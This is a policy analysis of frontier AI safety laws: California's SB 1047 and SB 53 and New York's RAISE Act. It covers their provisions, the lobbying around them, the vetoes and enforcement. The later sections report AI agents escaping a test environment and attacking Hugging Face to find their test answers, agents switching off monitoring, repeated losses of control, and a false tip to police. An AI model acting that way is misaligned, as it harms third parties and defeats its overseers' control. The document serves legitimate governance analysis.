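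| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the Division | Redacted copy published |

Some companies had worried most about the Frontier Model Division. In the February version, developers had to follow its guidance, so it could have tightened the rules over time without a new law. By July, developers only had to consider the guidance. After the August amendments, the Government Operations Agency would have issued guidance, adjusted the compute thresholds, and set binding rules for auditors.

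The change in penalties mattered more. Suppose the developer in the example trained its model with poor security, but nobody stole it. The July text allowed the attorney general to seek a penalty for that, but under the final text she or he would first have had to show an imminent threat to public safety.

The final bill still allowed some enforcement before harm, because the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The July text had allowed injunctions only after harm or an imminent threat, and the final version dropped that condition. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains that California law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The state could have sued over a dangerous release before anyone died, but it would have had to meet a high standard of proof.

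Bustamante, in a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes the August amendments as a response to industry advice. Anthropic's advice is the easiest to trace. In July, the company had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In its 21 August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the new version about halfway between the original bill and its own proposals. Some changes were stricter on companies, since audits would have started two years earlier and the release ban would have covered more uses. Wiener gave up most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm and got more outside checking in return.

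### Supporters and opponents

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August. Although the amendments had made the bill milder in most respects, the Senate approved it by a narrower margin the next day, 30 to 9.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office called it a "light touch" measure that put the largest companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold". The bill's defenders evidently wanted to distinguish it from proposals to stop or cap AI development.

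In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that developers would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or a government agency's permission to train or release a model. They also called the bill less restrictive than similar rules in Europe, which is only partly true. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and its fines do not depend on harm, but the AI Act has no explicit release ban and does not require yearly outside audits.

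Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said in late August that California should probably pass the bill. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it, including some from companies that opposed it.

Anthropic, which would have had to meet the bill's safety minimums, wrote to Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but it said it was not certain and stopped short of endorsing the bill. It liked the requirement that developers publish safety protocols and be honest about them, and it expected the threat of liability to encourage them to make the protocols effective. It warned that under disclosure alone, a company could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. Its remaining concerns included the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before harm occurred and the possibility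 that the state might write poor rules for auditors.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon wanted the federal government to regulate frontier AI instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. He added that leaving California would not exempt a company, since the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state. Google and Meta also objected, according to ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill could make the state unfavourable for developing and deploying AI.

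Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, campaigned hard against the bill. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that "arbitrary and shifting thresholds" would burden startups. The bill's cost test weakens this argument, since few startups could spend $100 million on one training run. The firm had a better case that the bill might have left startups that build on other companies' open models with fewer good models to choose from.

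In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements premature and likely to duplicate federal work.

Some researchers objected to regulating models at all. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, compared a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a bomb, and wanted laws to regulate applications instead. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that regulating basic technology would end innovation. Li worried most about universities and small companies that depend on open models. Their arguments shouldn't be dismissed, but they deserve careful examination because Meta opposed the bill and Li had a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

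Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing the bill on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". After the amendments, two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), told the Assembly's speaker that the bill should still not pass. They argued that the standards and tests needed to carry it out were underdeveloped, so legislators had too little evidence for such a restrictive law. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. They also raised competition with China by name, warning that America's lead was "by no means guaranteed", but they were arguing against safety duties rather than a limit on pace.

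Lofgren and Eshoo also pointed out that a developer in another state could publish a dangerous model that Californians could then download. The bill would have dealt with much of this problem, because the leading developers all do business in California, but it could not have stopped a foreign developer with no ties to the state. Their objection that tests were immature is harder to answer, because a release ban based on "unreasonable risk" requires someone to estimate the risk, and in 2024 experts disagreed widely about how to do that. But that uncertainty is also a reason for caution about releasing the models, and a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a good defence if its estimate proved wrong.

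### The governor's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did not act, and said the state had a role in dealing with national security risks from AI. He objected to the bill's design and did not cite federal preemption or any other legal obstacle.

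The first was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. This is a fair criticism of any compute threshold. A model trained narrowly on biological data can help with dangerous research after far less training than a general chatbot. The agency's power to update the compute threshold would not have fixed this, because a cheap model would still have fallen below the $100 million cost threshold.

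SB 1047 used a model's size to determine which developers had to test their models, not as proof of danger. The release ban then depended on the risk that remained. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar approach, with compute as an initial filter. A size threshold can miss some dangerous small models, which is a reason to add another rule for them but does not by itself make it wrong to test the large ones.

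Newsom's second objection was that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument during the EU negotiations. The argument works well for a hiring tool or a medical device, where most of the danger comes from where and how people use it, but less well for biological weapons. Someone seeking help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, so a law that exempted ordinary chatbots would exempt the product the legislature was worried about. The bill also required developers to assess the model as a whole, rather than run a separate safety process for every function.

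Newsom opened his veto message with California's lead in AI, claiming that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He presented this mainly as a reason to take regulation seriously. Concern for the industry clearly influenced him. He warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", and at a conference earlier that month he had worried publicly about its chilling effect on open-source development. The message contains less evidence that he feared a particular competitor. He named neither China nor another state, and he did not predict that companies would leave.

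Newsom also wanted regulation based on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and the same day he announced a group of experts to advise the state. This preference is hard to reconcile with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe, since evidence about catastrophic risk will always be incomplete until one happens. But tests of models can supply some of that evidence earlier, and the bill would have required developers to run and record them. Newsom described AI as fast-moving and said regulation would have to keep up with it, but he did not discuss whether the law should slow it down.

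Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of large corporations, and said it left the companies building AI with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Economic Security California Action, in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), called it a forfeited opportunity to put guardrails around AI development. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it did not try. The Senate had passed the bill by more than that margin, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of it.

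### Whether a broader bill would have fared better

If Newsom wanted smaller models covered, he seemed to be asking for a bill he would have been even less likely to sign. Such a bill would have placed duties on startups, universities and open-source developers, and protecting these groups was one of the opponents' main reasons for rejecting SB 1047. His argument about model size would then look like a justification for a decision he made on other grounds.

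Newsom wanted a model's legal duties to depend on the risk it posed, rather than the same duties applied to more models. Such a law could cover a small model that controls part of the power grid and exempt a large one when it summarises emails. It would cover more developers in principle but might burden most of them less. Newsom had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so his preference for narrower rules was at least partly sincere.

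Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 makes it doubtful that regulating models by size was his main objection. He signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and does not vary its duties according to how people use a model. He may have changed his mind about compute thresholds, perhaps because of the experts' advice. More likely, he objected to what SB 1047 demanded of companies above the threshold, since SB 53 has no release ban, shutdown requirement or compulsory outside audit.

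## California's SB 53

Three people led the expert group that Newsom announced on the day of his veto: Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener then expanded SB 53, which had been a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to follow much of the group's advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

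### Why the experts favoured disclosure

The group called its approach "trust but verify". Under it, developers choose and publish their own safety practices, and someone outside the company checks whether they are telling the truth. The argument starts from the evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers can err by acting too early or too late.

A disclosure duty lets lawmakers postpone choosing a safety test until they know more. Each developer describes its tests and the results, and lawmakers can compare them before making any one test compulsory. If lawmakers in 2025 had wanted to require every developer to test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon, they would have had to pick a test while researchers still disagreed about which ones worked. Companies might then have gone on using that test long after better ones existed. If lawmakers had waited for researchers to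 agree, a model might have helped someone build such a weapon in the meantime.

Voluntary disclosure had not been enough. Many companies had published safety frameworks by 2025. According to the law firm Jones Walker, however, the experts considered much of this transparency performative and found "systemic opacity in key areas".

The evidence dilemma is a better argument against detailed rules than against general ones. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, doesn't require a particular test, and what counts as reasonable can change as researchers learn more. But the duty is vague, so developers may not know what it requires until a court rules, possibly after a disaster. If evidence arrives too slowly compared with new capabilities, a legislature can try to speed up the evidence or slow down the capabilities, and SB 53 is designed only to speed up the evidence.

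It is doubtful that SB 53 will produce evidence soon enough to guide new legislation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers can publish risk summaries on the day they release a model, so the public may not learn of its dangers any earlier. The state must begin issuing anonymised annual reports on safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Lawmakers who waited for the first report would then need months more to pass a bill. Given how quickly Claude took over Anthropic's coding, a new statute could easily rest on evidence about models that developers had already replaced.

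### Who must publish what

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines two tiers of developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts small firms from the heavier duties, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and has little revenue.

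A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the security of unreleased models, and the review of risks before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

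The law sets no minimum standard for the developer's approach to each topic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The legislature seems to have recognised this gap, because its findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which SB 53 does not itself require.

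With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. Companies below the revenue threshold list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators took part, and a developer that used none can report that. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

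SB 53 also overrides any rule that a California city or county adopts on or after January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, cannot add a stricter rule.

### What developers tell only the state

A company can use an unreleased model for its own research without telling the public anything about it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This part of the law bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, but it imposes no waiting period, and a company can keep using the model whatever the summary contains. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot know whether they include warnings.

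The same office receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but if they find an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's text, published by Counsel Stack, allows the emergency office or the attorney general to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they cannot obtain the reports through a public records request.

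The law's definition of an incident matters more than these deadlines. It recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

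Only the clause on deception requires a report before anyone has been harmed. If a thief copies the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the company does not have to file an incident report with the state until the theft leads to an injury or a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. Waiting for harm is a serious flaw in a law meant to reveal danger early, because the theft is useful evidence of danger even if the thief has not yet used the model.

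### Whistleblowers, false statements and fines

Under SB 53, no state agency has a power like the EU AI Office's to examine a model, so the law relies heavily on insiders to reveal whether a company's documents are true. A developer may not stop employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and an employee who successfully sues over a violation can recover legal fees.

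A safety researcher may well know that the company skipped a test it claims to have run. But an engineer on another team who notices the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly underestimates a risk probably does not break the law.

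Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of these publication and reporting duties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Even the smallest developer that the law counts as large earns more than that in a day. In the running example, one maximum fine would be about 0.3% of the training compute cost, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed about $31 million for a first violation that caused harm. Bad publicity probably deters developers more than the fine does.

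### From bill to law

SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold and written safety plan. It left out the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the outside audits, the security requirements before training, the duty of reasonable care and the duties for cloud companies.

Late amendments narrowed the bill further. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version required developers to report incidents to the attorney general, who could also change the definition of a large developer by regulation. It also required yearly outside audits from 2030. The California Legislature's summary for senators shows that amendments on 5 September redirected incident reports to the emergency office, removed the audits, and allowed the Department of Technology only to recommend new definitions to the legislature. As with SB 1047's Frontier Model Division a year earlier,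 lawmakers removed an official's power to extend the law without them. One amendment made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which the July version had set at more than 100 deaths.

No version of SB 53 contained a release ban or a pace limit, so lobbying during its passage cannot have removed one. But Wiener had just lost a stricter bill to a veto and had little reason to propose another like it.

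Anthropic endorsed the bill in early September 2025. It would have preferred a federal law but argued that powerful AI would keep advancing in the meantime. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a similar agreement with a federal agency. The final law went a little way towards this by allowing the emergency office to accept incident reports made under a suitable federal standard. Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups representing large technology companies opposed the bill. Still, the opposition was milder than in 2024, and Meta called the signed law a positive step. This may be because the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in its findings.

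The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. It had approved SB 1047 by 30 to 9. The milder bill therefore had about the same support among senators, and the important difference was that Newsom was willing to sign it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework.

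The governor's office presented the law as good for the industry. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), put California's share of American AI job postings at 15.7%, "well ahead of" Texas and New York. Newsom's veto message had not compared California with other states by name. The office used the comparison to boast about California's lead, and did not warn that companies might leave.

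### The Hugging Face incident

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Such disputes are likely whenever a state enforces a document that the developer wrote, because vague wording helps the developer.

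The law faced a more severe test in July, when OpenAI was running experimental models through cybersecurity tests in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the state's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents running on these models got out and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to their test.

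OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, but SB 53 did not require it to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, relays Politico's finding that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, as did similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the incident did not meet the law's definitions because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

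The clause on deception comes closer. OpenAI had designed its tests to measure hacking, so it could not easily claim they were meant to provoke an escape from its own controls. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI as well as getting past its barriers, and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A later discovery might fit the clause better. Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used for internal work, outside any test, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The state would still have to prove the increase in risk.

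In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covered only conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the break-in at Hugging Face but not an attack by agents on their own developer's systems. It would also exclude the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, because submitting a tip bypasses no security controls.

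### The state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. At the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI while continuing to monitor compliance with state law across the industry (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

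The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The title page does not cite SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still support the state's case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

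Some of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But OpenAI's internal policies may go beyond its framework, and a misleading claim about test security is not necessarily one about catastrophic risk. Suing under the Unfair Competition Law avoids these difficulties, but the penalty is only $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If Bonta had seen a clear breach of SB 53, he would have had good reason to seek its larger fines directly.

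The suit also asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices, give up any profits from them and remove the nuisance. Such an order could force OpenAI to improve its test environments before running more experiments, which SB 53 does not explicitly allow the state to demand, but it would still set a safety minimum rather than a pace limit. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

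The investigation bears on whether disclosure works. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI then admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The most important evidence in 2026 therefore came from the victim, from OpenAI's voluntary statements and from an investigation. State officials may have learned more from SB 53's confidential reports, but if those reports had already covered all the incidents, Bonta probably would not have presented the number as a recent admission.

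In November, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups went further, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) contends that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not understand, and that they "must be stopped". A court that accepted this in full might halt development in a way no frontier AI law does. It would also have to use a general business statute to decide a question that the legislature has left open.

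### Proposals to strengthen the law

Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. Earlier that month he had signed a law to certify independent verification organisations, outside bodies with enough technical expertise to review models for safety risks. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for certification. It also told the agency to send him recommendations by 16 November on whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

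- Large developers would host verification organisations inside their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations.
- Verification organisations would set adequate standards for independently checking developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which a verification organisation would keep testing.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

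The order did not itself require the advice to be published, because the agency had to submit it to the governor's office. Any of the four changes would also need a new statute.

Widening the definition of an incident would probably help soonest, because it needs no new institutions. If the definition had covered every loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report each of its 80 or more cases within 15 days of discovering it. Independent checks would fill the largest gap in "trust but verify", but the state may have no certified organisations to do them until well into 2027. Even then, a verifier that checked only whether a developer followed its own framework could approve a very weak framework.

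The kill switch attracted the most attention because Newsom had vetoed a similar requirement in SB 1047. The order revived parts of that bill, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Five days later, the governor appointed experts to help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). However, a switch alone would have done little in July, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone. The company would also have needed monitoring good enough to detect when to shut them down.

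In November Singer and colleagues published a guide to implementing SB 53. They call the law a critical first step and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Their knowledge of the law makes their judgement valuable, but they are not detached critics. One of them, Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's expert group and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the emergency office that receives reports under the law.

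Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for a disclosure-first strategy. If AI systems took over AI research entirely, a company might train several generations of models between quarterly summaries, and the state would learn about each too late to respond. In his order, Newsom acknowledges that many Americans, including some company leaders, had called on the industry to pace its development. Yet none of the four changes he asked the agency to study would slow a developer whose models passed the checks.

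## New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was stricter than SB 53, the law California enacted three months later. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of grave harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of it with language from SB 53. The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the release ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

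### From the June bill to the March law

Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, sponsored the bill. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores gave the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and some replied in detail. An earlier version, which the New York State Senate published, required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers. It also made companies write a safety protocol before training their first covered model.

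None of these provisions remained when both houses passed the bill on 12 June, so Hochul cannot have removed them. Some legal summaries are wrong about the audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* attributes the audit's removal to the March amendment, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an audit among the signed bill's duties.

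A governor of New York can bargain over a bill after it has passed. Hochul does this through "chapter amendments", agreeing to sign a bill if legislators promise to change it soon afterwards (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She had more leverage over the RAISE Act because it would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). On 9 December she sent the bill back with its text crossed out and replaced with language almost identical to SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). The sponsors then won back a few provisions (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025).

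| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Deal of December 2025 | Law signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Main duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the deal; lighter duties for any developer above 10^26 operations |
| Conditional release ban | Yes | No | No |
| Third-party audit | No | No | No |
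| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general, who would also receive incident reports with the state's homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as the deal |

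The change in coverage matters most for start-ups. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company with no revenue that many people believe is training large models. If such a company carried out the roughly $310 million training run in the earlier example, the June bill would have given it the same duties as OpenAI. Under the March law, it would have to publish basic facts about the model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework. The law's fines for breaching these duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up faces no stated penalty.

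The June bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the sponsors wanted to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. But a company that distilled models cheaply would have had duties under the June bill only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A critic quoted in the article, who said the rewrite of the bill "let China off the hook", was therefore only partly right.

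### What happened to the release ban

The June text barred a large developer from releasing or using any frontier model whose deployment "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate clause required the developer to put "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk in place before deployment. The attorney general could have sought a fine for breaking either rule, or asked a court for an injunction to stop the release.

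Hochul's December draft removed both rules. Lapowsky noted that a developer would have to publish the results of its safety tests but could still release a model that failed them. The sponsors did not get the ban restored. According to City & State, the deal required only a warning in the developer's safety plan.

The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), does not explicitly require a warning. A developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively itself. It must also follow its own framework. If it promises there to withhold a model above a certain level of risk, releasing that model would break the law and could cost the developer $1 million. But, as under SB 53, a developer can leave out such a promise or weaken it before a release.

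New York's conditional release ban may have been in force for about a week in March 2026. Hochul signed the June text itself in December 2025, and it was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, around 19 March. The amendment that repealed that text and moved the starting date to 2027 became law on 27 March. Both houses had passed the amendment before the ban's effective date, so the ban probably changed nobody's plans.

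### What developers must do from January 2027

A large developer must publish a safety framework on the same ten topics as in California. The wording differs slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's wording makes a vague framework harder to defend, but it sets no standard for how well a developer must handle the risk. Developers must review their frameworks every year and, as in California, publish a transparency report by the day they release a model.

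The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was the sponsors' most visible gain over California, which allows 15 days. The clock starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states set a 24-hour deadline when there is imminent danger.

However, the three-day deadline now applies to far fewer events and may exclude the most informative ones. The June text counted the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. These events only had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final law uses California's definition, which mostly requires that somebody has already been hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under the June definition, provided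 the models had a sufficient connection to New York. It probably would not have to under the final law, for the same reasons that the attack fell outside SB 53.

As in California, large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but in New York they need the new office's agreement to follow a different schedule. Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower section of its own, a weakness that will make the state depend more heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

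The ownership disclosure has no counterpart in SB 53. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded one must name only owners of at least 50%. Developers must also list their New York offices, provide three contacts, and renew the statement at least every two years. The law divides the cost of running the new state office among the large developers.

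A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current statement and payment of its share. This is the only provision in the final law that places a condition on development itself. It resembles a licence, but the developer has to supply information about the company, not evidence that its models are safe, and the law does not say that the office can refuse a complete statement. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file, or $365,000 over a year. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the attorney general can also seek the larger fines for a missing statement.

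### How far the new office could go

The state has named the body the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September, Spangler reported that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would oversee the law's introduction (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

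DIGIT can write regulations to implement the law, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. DIGIT can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency. The statute gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including information gathered after an incident.

DIGIT could therefore probably make up for much of what the narrow definition of an incident leaves out. For instance, it could require large developers to report every escape from a test environment, even if nobody was hurt. Its power to add reporting requirements would mean little if it could demand only the reports that the statute already lists, although a developer might object that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition.

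It is less clear whether DIGIT could set minimum standards for the frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls DIGIT's rulemaking and enforcement authority "broad". DIGIT could plausibly define what counts as a detailed description of a safeguard and reject a framework that devotes one sentence to cybersecurity. Requiring a particular level of security would be harder to justify, because the statute requires developers to describe and follow their own practices without specifying how strong they must be.

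In May 2026 Gounardes introduced *Senate Bill S10456* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would require DIGIT to adopt minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. The standards would have to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill suggests that he doubted DIGIT already had this power, although he may just have wanted to make sure it acted. On the same day he introduced *S. 10373* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would require an outside verifier to check each year whether a developer had followed its framework. The Senate referred both bills to its technology committee.

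A release ban or a pace limit would almost certainly need a new statute. DIGIT's regulations have to implement the existing law, and nothing in that law forbids the release of a dangerous model or restricts training compute. DIGIT can recommend changes to the law, but its first annual report is not due until January 2028.

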